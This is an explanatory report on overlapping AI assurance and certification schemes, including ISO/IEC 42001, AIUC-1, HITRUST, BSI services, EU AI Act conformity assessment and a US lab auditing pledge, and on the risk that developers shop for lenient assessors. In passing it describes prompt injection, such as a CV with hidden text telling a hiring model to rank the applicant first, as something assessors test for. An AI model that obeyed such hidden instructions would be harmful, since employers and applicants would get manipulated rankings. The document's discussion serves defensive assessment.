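# Overlapping AI assurance schemes and the risk of certification shopping

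## What is an AI assurance scheme, and what is certification shopping?

AI assurance means gathering and communicating evidence on whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The evidence can come from tests of a model, a company's records or interviews with its staff. It is used mostly by outsiders, such as a regulator or a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic tool. They usually cannot inspect the system themselves, so they rely on somebody who has.

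Hundreds of British firms already offer AI assurance, according to BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, which itself sells AI audits. BSI noted that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about independence. In its survey of 8,911 working people in eight countries, 63% of the senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

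In most of this market, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. This "developer pays" arrangement gives the company some reason to look for a lenient assessor and the freedom to hire one. Certification shopping means choosing a scheme, certifier or scope because it makes certification easiest to get.

### The working parts

A standard is a document that sets requirements or guidance, but it does not certify anyone by itself. A scheme adds rules on who may assess against the standard, how they do so, how long a result lasts, and what mark or report the client receives. The certification body, or certifier, carries out the assessment and issues the certificate. Accreditation is a check by a recognised body that the certifier is competent and impartial.

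People often confuse these parts, especially in the phrase "ISO certified". ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that advertises an ISO certificate bought it from a separate organisation, usually a private firm. According to ISO's help pages, ISO has no authority over these certifiers and does not monitor or endorse their work. It also does not let companies use its logo in connection with certification.

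Schemes also differ in what they assess. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs some part of its affairs, and an audit of it examines the organisation. Product certification examines the thing that the organisation sells. Certification of persons examines an individual's competence, for instance an auditor's. Each kind has its own rulebook for certifiers, as the regional accreditation group APAC lists them: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17024 for persons. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes information-technology standards jointly with ISO.)

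Assurance schemes also differ in who does the assessing. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself or pays someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does the checking. Much AI assurance is still first-party. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary guidance with no official certificate.

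### One certificate, link by link

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers have started asking for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published this standard, the first international one for AI management systems, in December 2023. ISO/IEC (2023) requires the company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat the risks of its AI, assess how its systems affect individuals and societies, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists reference controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk. The company need not adopt every control, but it must justify each one it includes or leaves out in a statement of applicability.

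The company therefore sets its own AI objectives, and the standard prescribes no maximum error rate or level of bias for the ranking software. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certifiers in Canada, found the standard "intentionally general" during a trial. The council concluded that, in higher-risk settings, the standard should be combined with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria.

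The company now hires a certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs how the certifier works, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists the clauses of both standards, which set out fairly exactly what happens next.

The company applies and states the scope it wants. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any material, including source code and raw data, is too sensitive to show. The audit goes ahead if the certifier decides it can audit adequately without that material. In stage 1, the auditors mainly study documents. In stage 2, they check that the system operates in practice and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They work from samples, using interviews, observation and reviews of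 records. The rules allow other methods but do not require auditors to test a model.

Auditors may find nonconformities, which are requirements that the company has not met. The certifier must verify that any major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but it need only accept a plan to correct a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

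Several of the rules protect the audit from commercial pressure. A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever the service is called. It may contract individual outside auditors but may not hand the audit to another firm. A mandatory annex sets out how to calculate audit time. The certifier can divide the hours among its team but cannot cut the total, so it cannot compete on price by shortening the audit.

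The requirements for auditors are less demanding. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and some supervised auditing. One year of AI work is little preparation for judging a frontier laboratory's risk controls, though the team as a whole must cover the technical fields in scope. Until the end of 2027, a team leader may count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

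In most countries, a national accreditation body checks the certifier. This is UKAS in the UK, ANAB in the United States and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents that applicants must meet. Assessors also watch certifiers at work on a client, and UKAS ran these witnessed assessments in the UK, the US, China and India. A certifier can hold several accreditations. BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first to hold UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its Dutch accreditation (BSI, 2025), and it added ANAB accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

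Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011 and agree to accept each other's results, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in others. UKAS sums this up as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran these agreements, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and ILAC for laboratories. According to Global ACI's letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), Global ACI replaced both on 1 January 2026 and combined their agreements into one Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. Most former members had moved across by April. The IAF and ILAC marks can stay in use until about January 2029, so buyers will see both old and new marks for some years.

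| Who checks | Whom | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The company | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| National accreditation body | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Fellow accreditation bodies | The national accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

IAF (2025) distinguished two degrees of sameness between certificates issued through this chain. Certificates are "equally reliable" when the certifiers conform to the same standard, and "equivalent" when the certified organisations do so as well. Both definitions depend on shared standards, not on how many clients a certifier refuses or how many major nonconformities it finds, which are the figures that would reveal a lenient certifier.

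Oversight of the certifier is also optional unless a law or a customer requires it. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. According to Sartoretto, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier that Canada accredited for the AI standard, cautioned against low-cost offers from non-accredited certifiers because no independent body has checked their competence or impartiality. MHM competes with those firms, but Costa is right that they lack this check.

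### What the certificate attests

To get its certificate, the company with the ranking software had to show an outside auditor that it has a process for managing AI risks and that it follows that process in the samples the auditor saw. This is useful to buyers because a company with no risk assessment, no one in charge and no record of its decisions should fail the audit.

The certificate does not show that the software ranks applicants fairly, or that any given model is safe. The think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders, and notes that their certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free of bias. The rules for certifiers, as listed in NABCB's checklist, require every certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products,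 processes or services. A note in the same rules adds that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

So a certified company could release a model that gives dangerous advice and its certificate might still be valid, if the company had assessed the risk, chosen controls that the auditors found adequate and followed its own procedure. To learn about the model, a buyer needs tests of the model or a product scheme. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) provides for using a management-system certificate within a product scheme to avoid repeating the same checks.

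Outsiders also see very little of the audit. The certifier writes its report for the client. Anyone may ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but most other information stays confidential unless the client agrees to release it. A company that barely passed can therefore show customers much the same certificate as one that passed with no findings.

### Three ways to shop

A company that needs certification can look for the scheme that is easier to pass. Suppose a hospital asks the maker of an AI tool for reading X-rays to supply "independent certification" without specifying a scheme. The maker could submit the tool to a product scheme that tests it on images, or have its own management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001. If it chooses the second because the tool might fail the first, it is shopping between schemes. Standards organisations, governments and private consortia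 all offer AI schemes, so the maker has many to choose from.

A company can also keep the same scheme and look for a more lenient certifier. According to UKAS, one of many accreditation bodies, seven certifiers were close to finishing its pilot for the AI standard in 2025, with 12 more behind them. A start-up that has never assessed its chatbot's impact on users might talk to four certifiers and gather that three would treat the gap as a major nonconformity, while the fourth would call it minor and accept a plan to fix it. The start-up could then hire the fourth. All four would use the same standard but differ in how strictly they check against it. Mark Thirlwell of BSI was referring to this danger when he warned of "radically different levels of assessment" among AI auditors, some of whom were issuing certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

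An organisation can also choose a narrower scope. The scope is the set of products, sites, activities and risks that a certificate covers, and under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation sets it itself. If the organisation is part of a larger entity, the word "organization" refers only to the part within the scope. An AI developer could certify the department that runs its customer-service assistant, leave out the teams that train its most capable models, and put the certificate on its home page. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the client must not imply that the certificate covers activities outside it. But readers still have to look up the scope to notice what is missing. Partial scopes are common, and CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

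Each of these choices can be legitimate. ISO advises companies to evaluate several certifiers before choosing one. A firm may prefer a certifier that knows its industry, or start with one department because it has never been audited. A choice counts as shopping when the company makes it to get an easier assessment, but companies seldom admit this. Evidence of shopping therefore tends to be indirect, such as clients gradually moving to lenient certifiers or certificates that leave out the riskiest work.

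### Three possible outcomes for the market

Certification shopping describes what one company does. People who worry about AI assurance also consider three possible outcomes for the whole market of schemes.

Convergence means that schemes become alike in what they require and how strictly they check it. This is not always an improvement, because schemes can converge at a lower level as easily as at a higher one, for example if five AI schemes all dropped their model tests.

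Fragmentation means that schemes with different requirements continue to coexist and do not recognise one another's results. A developer that sells in several countries might then need several audits of the same system.

In a race to the bottom, competition for clients lowers the requirements, or the rigour of checking, across a whole market. One lax certifier leads to this only if the others become lax too, or lose so much business to it that its practice becomes the norm. A race to the bottom can happen even when all certifiers use the same standard. They could all keep auditing against the same edition of ISO/IEC 42001 while reporting fewer and milder findings each year, and a comparison of the published texts alone would not reveal the decline.

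The number of schemes is therefore a poor guide to their rigour. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a UK government unit, gives the example of sustainability, where different assurance models operate in parallel under high-level international agreements on matters such as biotrade. Something similar may happen with AI in Europe. A European standard published in July 2026 covers how providers of high-risk AI organise and document their quality controls under the EU's AI Act, and it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 without replacing it. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, which would leave the requirements of each intact. The harm CEPA foresees is the added cost, which large companies can absorb but which may leave small vendors struggling to pay for consultants and auditors.

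## Which AI assurance schemes exist, and where do they overlap?

Two attempts in 2026 to measure the field produced large numbers, but neither counted assurance schemes themselves. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries from the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute in London. ISO/IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency ITU each had more than 50 entries.

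As Schiff points out, there are fewer than 517 separate standards. The database gives each version of some documents its own entry, so IEEE 3302 appears three times. It also defines AI broadly. The AI Standards Hub lists test methods for lower-back support robots alongside guidance on AI risk management. Many entries define terms or describe test methods, and a company cannot be certified against a standard that only defines terms.

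A large number of standards doesn't have to cause confusion. Schiff cites a 2010 study by Biddle and colleagues that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop. Few laptop buyers have ever had to think about them, because each standard serves a different purpose. Confusion arises when several documents cover the same question but give different answers, and counting the documents doesn't show whether they conflict. Schiff expects such conflicts in AI and thinks companies will struggle to tell which standards are authoritative and of good quality.

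Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as sending e-mail, with little supervision), mapped 18 AI-security initiatives in a blog post. It wrote that "at least six" of them began between April and August 2026. The map also includes older groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

For each initiative, Zenity recorded the aim, the founders and backers, and whether it had released anything. Zenity used its judgement about what to include, and left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open models, because its purpose is to stop a few firms from controlling frontier AI. Only two or three of the 18 initiatives work on certification and compliance, so the total is a poor guide to how many certificates a developer can choose from. Zenity found that seven were working on the security of AI agents, mostly without visible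 coordination, and it expects incompatible standards to result. Zenity sells products for securing agents, so it gains if companies find the field hard to navigate. Still, the duplication it describes also appears among certificates.

### Guidance without a certificate

Schiff distinguishes requirements for a process, such as carrying out an impact assessment, from requirements for an outcome, such as a maximum error rate. Process requirements are easier to audit, but meeting them does not guarantee a good product, and the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001. Outcome requirements apply to the product itself, but companies may find ways to game them.

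NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses process, setting out four functions for an organisation to perform: govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST issues no certificate for its AI Risk Management Framework, but private assessors offer their own assessments. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* uses the framework together with ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard, to judge how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. The client can then tell customers that an independent body assessed the product against NIST's framework, although NIST has no part in the judgement. Another firm could base a much less demanding assessment on the same framework, and buyers would see NIST's name on both.

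ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It is also a standard rather than a scheme, so a buyer still has to ask who checked a company's claim to conform to it.

IEEE runs a scheme called CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems against ethical criteria that include transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Such criteria are hard to apply uniformly. Schiff notes that bias can mean anything from a gap in false-positive rates between two groups to the effects of historical discrimination. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the same system, and a developer could choose the assessor whose definition suits its interests.

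### Certificates for security and for agents

HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying the security of health data, also certifies the security of deployed AI systems. It has 44 AI security controls, and a client must implement every one that applies to its system. An outside assessor tests all of these controls, and HITRUST's staff then review the assessor's work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, the company chooses its controls and the auditors check samples.

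HITRUST draws this contrast in marketing aimed at companies choosing between the two, and adds that buyers cannot easily distinguish a rigorous ISO/IEC 42001 audit from a weak one. HITRUST has an obvious interest in this argument, though it is right about the sampling. A fixed list also makes certificates easier to compare. However, the certificate is narrow, since a very secure system can still give wrong or unfair answers. HITRUST also advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments are free of breaches. That figure is not specific to AI, and without a comparison with similar uncertified companies, it cannot show that certification prevented any breaches.

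AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. It belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents, according to a press release from KPMG, whose US firm holds the certificate for one of its own AI capabilities. Once a client knows where it falls short, AIUC's team helps it close the gaps by changing its policies, working practices and technology, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI.

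AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios. It looks for made-up answers, data leaks, unsafe tool use, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that holds the certificate, reports thousands of such scenarios, with tests at least every quarter. Finally, an outside firm audits the client's evidence and repeats the audit each year. BSI, one of these firms, examines governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

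The auditing firm Schellman stresses that it assesses clients but does not advise them. AIUC does both, helping the client prepare and then running the technical tests, which are probably the most informative part of the process for a buyer. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are not allowed to combine advice with certification. AIUC also approves its own auditors, whereas national accreditation bodies do this for ISO/IEC 42001. But when a client buys its insurance, AIUC has a reason for rigour that most certifiers lack, because it may have to pay for the damage if it tested the client's agent badly.

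In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA also developed SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on the controls of a company that provides services to others. Many software vendors already buy one because their customers ask for it. Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, notes that SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses, so the two have not competed. The partnership could bring AIUC-1 to vendors who would not otherwise have sought an AI certificate.

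According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has proposed updates to the criteria that accountants use for SOC 2 reports, with comments open until mid-January. A buyer who compares two SOC 2 reports over the next few years may need to check which edition of the criteria each accountant applied.

The Cloud Security Alliance has its own AI scheme, with a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. In its guidelines for auditing companies that provide AI applications, it tells auditors to collect the company's existing assurance reports, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 (the international standard for information security), and to check whether AI risks were within their scope. Auditors should also look for records of attack tests by independent specialists, and for an independent audit of the application's controls at least every 12 months. The AI assessment therefore draws a good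 deal on other auditors' work, and a weak SOC 2 report could weaken it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes assessment results in its STAR Registry, a public list that includes both self-assessments and third-party certificates. In June 2026, it announced that the registry would also show which providers hold AIUC-1 certificates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This helps buyers find certified agents. But according to KPMG's press release, the CSA helped develop AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent judgement of the scheme's quality.

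### Tests of performance, and national schemes

BSI sells a range of AI assessments. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported on three of them in October 2026. One is the assessment built on NIST's framework. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* covers models that a company has adapted for its own use, and tests their outputs against measurable criteria in realistic situations. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* are for biometric systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Assessors examine the technical documentation, the quality management system and supporting evidence. BSI secured accreditation for this work before the launch.

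BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page lists these three services and four others: ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the AIUC-1 audit, a performance test for AI systems in general, and the AI Foundation Framework. The framework has seven modules, five on management and two on performance and resilience. The client chooses the modules and the level it wants to reach, and earns a BSI Mark of Trust (BSI, 2026). Two companies could therefore both earn the mark even if one had its model tested and the other had only its management assessed. A buyer who sees BSI's name on a vendor's website needs to find out which of the seven services the vendor bought.

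Singapore's AI Verify comes from a government initiative. For traditional AI models, it combines a checklist of governance processes with three technical tests (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). For applications built on large language models, it offers safety and capability benchmarks and automated red-teaming, in which software generates hostile prompts to provoke bad outputs. A company can run the tools itself and gets a standardised report to show customers, but no certificate.

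Singapore has also tried out a market for outside testers. In a pilot described in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation reasoned that work on model safety is necessary but not sufficient, because a deployed application has to be more reliable than the general-purpose model inside it. If this is right, a bank that runs a customer chatbot cannot rely on the model developer's certificates and has to test the chatbot with its own documents and customers' questions.

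Germany has several schemes. Its Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) has a criteria catalogue for AI cloud services, called AIC4, and plans criteria for other uses. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the office published a draft of a broader audit framework, A5, and took comments until the end of August. The framework is for companies that provide or operate AI systems and for the people responsible for those systems. Another project, MISSION KI, has produced a quality standard and a testing portal. VDE, a German technology association that itself tests and certifies products, says on its *MISSION KI* page that the standard gives public buyers uniform criteria for comparing AI products.

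The table compares five schemes with the NIST framework.

| | What it covers | Process or performance | Who assesses | Main evidence | How often | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Both | AIUC and an auditor it approves | Attack tests, policies, controls | Tests quarterly, audit yearly | Entry in the CSA's registry |
| HITRUST AI security | Deployed AI systems | Security controls in operation | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | Tests of every applicable control | Every one or two years | Report, if the client shares it |
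| CSA's AI scheme | AI applications and their hosting | Mostly process | Independent auditor or the company itself | Earlier audits, records of attack tests | Independent audit at least yearly | Entry in the CSA's registry |
| BSI AI Performance | One AI system or component | Performance | BSI | Tests of the maker's claims | When the client orders it | Letter, if the client shares it |
| AI Verify | AI models and applications | Both | The company or a tester it hires | Checklist and technical tests | When the company chooses | Report, if the company shares it |
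| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of AI risk | Process | No official assessor | None prescribed | No set cycle | No official result |

### Shared texts, shared auditors

Many of these schemes draw on the same documents. Fieldguide says AIUC-1 puts into practice ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and two catalogues of attacks on AI systems. One catalogue comes from OWASP, a software-security group. HITRUST also maps its controls to OWASP's guidance and to NIST and ISO/IEC publications. A developer that has prepared for one certificate has therefore done some of the work for another. The audit firm Sensiba tells clients that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them a head start on AIUC-1, particularly in governance and data security.

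Schemes that draw on the same sources can still differ in how strictly they check. Suppose two schemes both require protection against prompt injection. A table matching the schemes' requirements would show these two requirements as the same. But in one scheme, the auditor reads the company's risk assessment and sees that somebody approved a filter, while in the other, a tester sends the product hundreds of hostile documents and counts how many get through.

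The schemes also share auditors. Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and then became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. It advertises the combination as a complete suite. Sensiba offers SOC 2, HITRUST and ISO 27001 work alongside AIUC-1. Using one firm and one set of interviews can save the client time and money. But an auditor who sells four services to a client could lose the fees for all four if a strict finding drives that client away.

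Some vendors hold several certificates instead of choosing one. Fieldguide, for example, has AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 report, which respectively cover how its agents behave, how it manages AI, and how it controls its services in general. A company that buys all three is not shopping for the easiest one. Shopping becomes possible when a vendor will pay for only one certificate and its customers will accept any of them. Small vendors with tight budgets are most likely to be in that position.

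### Competing certificates in US health care

The United States once seemed likely to get a single system for assuring health care AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) promoted a nationwide network of laboratories that would assess AI tools for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reported around the start of 2026 that the plan was dead and that "the landscape has fractured". In the second half of 2025, several organisations had announced certification programmes instead, though some had only said they intended to create one. Two organisations, URAC and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), had something concrete to offer.

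URAC, which has assessed health-care organisations for 35 years, launched an AI programme in September 2025. It certifies developers and users such as hospitals on separate tracks, though URAC calls this accreditation. URAC's head, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that the programme examines "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". The assessment includes contracts, data and transparency. About ten organisations had signed up, among them start-ups and academic medical centres.

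The CTA, a trade association for technology companies, published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month. It focuses more on the product than URAC's programme does, with benchmarks for verifying data, explaining outputs, recalibrating the model and testing it in deployment. It does not cover generative AI, how developers train their models, or ambient scribes, which write up a consultation while doctor and patient talk. The biggest difference from URAC's programme is that developers declare their own compliance. The CTA does not review them or issue a badge, and it does not know how widely developers use the standard.

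A hospital choosing software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might thus hear from one vendor that it has URAC accreditation, from another that it meets the CTA standard and from a third that HITRUST has certified its AI security. URAC would have reviewed how the first vendor runs its AI programme. The second vendor might have tested its software thoroughly, but the hospital would have only the vendor's word for it. The third would have shown that its system is hard to break into. None of these can replace the others, and the hospital would still have to find out how many sepsis cases each product misses among patients like its own.

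According to Griffin, organisations seldom seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators hesitate to require something that few organisations have. More than 20 states had approached URAC about using its programme in some way. The Affordable Care Act provides a precedent, as it requires health plans sold on the public exchanges to have accreditation from a recognised body. If a state wrote one programme into law, that programme's owner would gain a large advantage over its competitors, whatever the relative merits of their programmes.

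Manufacturers complained that the CTA's standard for step counters in wearable devices was too easy to meet, and the CTA raised the requirements, according to its own director of standards, Kerri Haresign. Health AI may not follow the same pattern. Anyone can check a step counter by counting their steps, but patients and most hospitals have no equally simple way to check a sepsis prediction, so a vendor with a better product gains less from a tougher standard.

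### One vendor, three certificates

The company whose software ranks job applicants already has its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its customers now want evidence about the software itself, so it is considering BSI's AI Performance assessment, HITRUST's AI security certification and AIUC-1.

Suppose the vendor has tested its software and found that it shortlists 31% of men and 29% of women. It also shortlists 36% of applicants under 40 but 24% of those aged 40 or over, so older applicants are a third less likely to get through. The vendor has not told anybody about the age gap.

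BSI's *AI Performance* service checks whether a system meets its maker's claims about performance, bias and robustness, using metrics from international standards. For example, a vendor of hiring software might claim that its shortlisting rates for men and women differ by no more than three percentage points. If BSI's tests confirmed this, BSI would issue a "Confirmation Letter" (BSI, *AI Performance* brochure, 2025). The letter would be accurate, but a customer could easily take it as proof that the software is fair.

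A good assessor might well press the vendor to include age. The same brochure discusses a lawsuit against the software company Workday, in which job applicants allege that its AI tools discriminate by age, race and disability. But the service starts from the vendor's claims, and the brochure promotes it to start-ups as a way to stand out in marketing and raise money. A buyer should therefore check which claims the letter omits. The buyer also needs to know whose applications BSI used in its tests, and whether the vendor has changed the model since.

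For the HITRUST certificate, the assessor would test the security controls that apply to the software. The assessor might check who can access applicants' personal data and how the system handles a CV with hidden text telling the model to rank the applicant first. Employers have good reason to care about both, but they would learn nothing about the gaps between men and women or between age groups, because those gaps are not security flaws.

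AIUC-1 would suit the product if it also acts as an agent, for instance by writing to candidates and booking interviews. AIUC would then test whether it invents qualifications, leaks one candidate's details to another or follows instructions hidden in a CV. HITRUST also covers the hidden-text attack, so a vendor with both certificates would probably pay to have it examined twice. The quarterly tests would reveal some problems introduced by updates, which a single letter from BSI would not. AIUC might miss the age gap, depending on its scenarios, because an attack test usually looks for individual bad outputs and the gap appears only when somebody compares the results for thousands of applicants.

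A vendor that wanted to hide the gap could choose the HITRUST certificate, or go to BSI with a claim that covers only men and women. Either way, it could truthfully advertise independent assurance. An honest vendor might make the same choice because its customers had just suffered a data breach, and outsiders could not tell the two apart. Employers also wouldn't learn whether the vendor had first tried another scheme and failed, since a registry such as the CSA's lists only the companies that passed.

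An employer could find the age gap by running the software on its own past applications and comparing shortlisting rates by age. The employer would need the applicants' ages and the vendor's permission.

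## How much choice of assessor do laws and pledges leave AI developers?

The vendor of the ranking software bought its certificates because customers asked for them, and it could pick any scheme and certifier those customers would accept. A law can narrow that choice by requiring an outside assessment, restricting who may carry it out, or having someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessor. A developer also has little reason to look for a lenient assessor if it gains nothing from passing.

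Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made some assessments compulsory and set conditions for the assessors. With one exception in EU law, they let the developer choose the assessor.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. Others are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment. This establishes whether the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.

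For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 requires self-assessment. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Software that ranks job applicants falls in one of these areas, so the vendor would decide for itself whether the software's gap between age groups is compatible with the Act. The vendor doesn't need to shop for a certifier because the Act doesn't require one. The main legal restraint is the risk that an authority will inspect the product later. Providers that break their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

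Biometric systems come under different rules. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the European Commission's "common specifications". Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

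The European quality-management standard of July 2026, known in draft as prEN 18286, is part of this programme. A maker of face-recognition software that applied only this standard would still need a notified body, because other standards have to cover requirements such as accuracy and data quality. Once the set is complete, though, the maker could apply all the standards and avoid outside assessment. For a provider that dislikes strict notified bodies, this would be easier than searching for a lenient one.

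A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of those designated for the work, in any member state, and pays the fee. For systems intended for police forces, immigration and asylum authorities, or EU institutions, however, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A company that sells the same face-recognition software to a stadium and to the police could therefore choose its assessor for the stadium's version but not for the police's.

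Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. It can demand further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it and, where relevant, examine the data used for training and testing. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. These powers go well beyond the sampling of records in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

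The Act also makes it harder to try several assessors in secret. The provider must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate must tell the other notified bodies and the national authority that oversees it. A company that failed in one country could still apply in another, but the new assessor would know about the refusal.

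Providers still have some room to shop. A provider can ask several notified bodies about their fees and methods before applying to any of them. It can also withdraw an application if it expects a refusal. Article 45 does not list withdrawn applications among the events that notified bodies must report to one another, although EU law on medical devices does require them to report withdrawals. A refusal also does not bind the next notified body, which may disagree in good faith.

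The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays these rules. The deadline for the uses in Annex III moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, so more biometric providers may be able to assess themselves from the start.

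The notified-body procedure covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, by contrast, most new proposals for outside assessment concern the developers of those models.

### A White House pledge to hire an auditor

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord on the oversight of advanced AI. Its signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to watch for risks, set up their own safety controls and have outsiders check that the controls work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord set no dates, but that the companies agreed to some in December.

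By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

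Under these deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Those standards are internal, so the company can decide both who examines it and what counts as passing. An auditor that thought the standards too weak would have to say so to a client that had only just hired it.

The accord also leaves open who may do the work. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) objects that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could both keep the promise to hire an external auditor through assessments of very different rigour. One might ask a team of specialists to spend three months trying to defeat its safeguards against cyberattacks, while the other might have the consultants who designed its controls check that its safety team meets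 every month.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. She recommends minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews, both of which would favour established firms like Schellman over new ones. Her objection is still sound, since none of the published deadlines addresses any of these gaps.

Passing such an audit brings no legal benefit, but it lets a company tell customers, investors and Congress that an outsider has examined its safety controls. That could be valuable while legislators are deciding how strictly to regulate the company.

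### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make outside assessment a legal requirement. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

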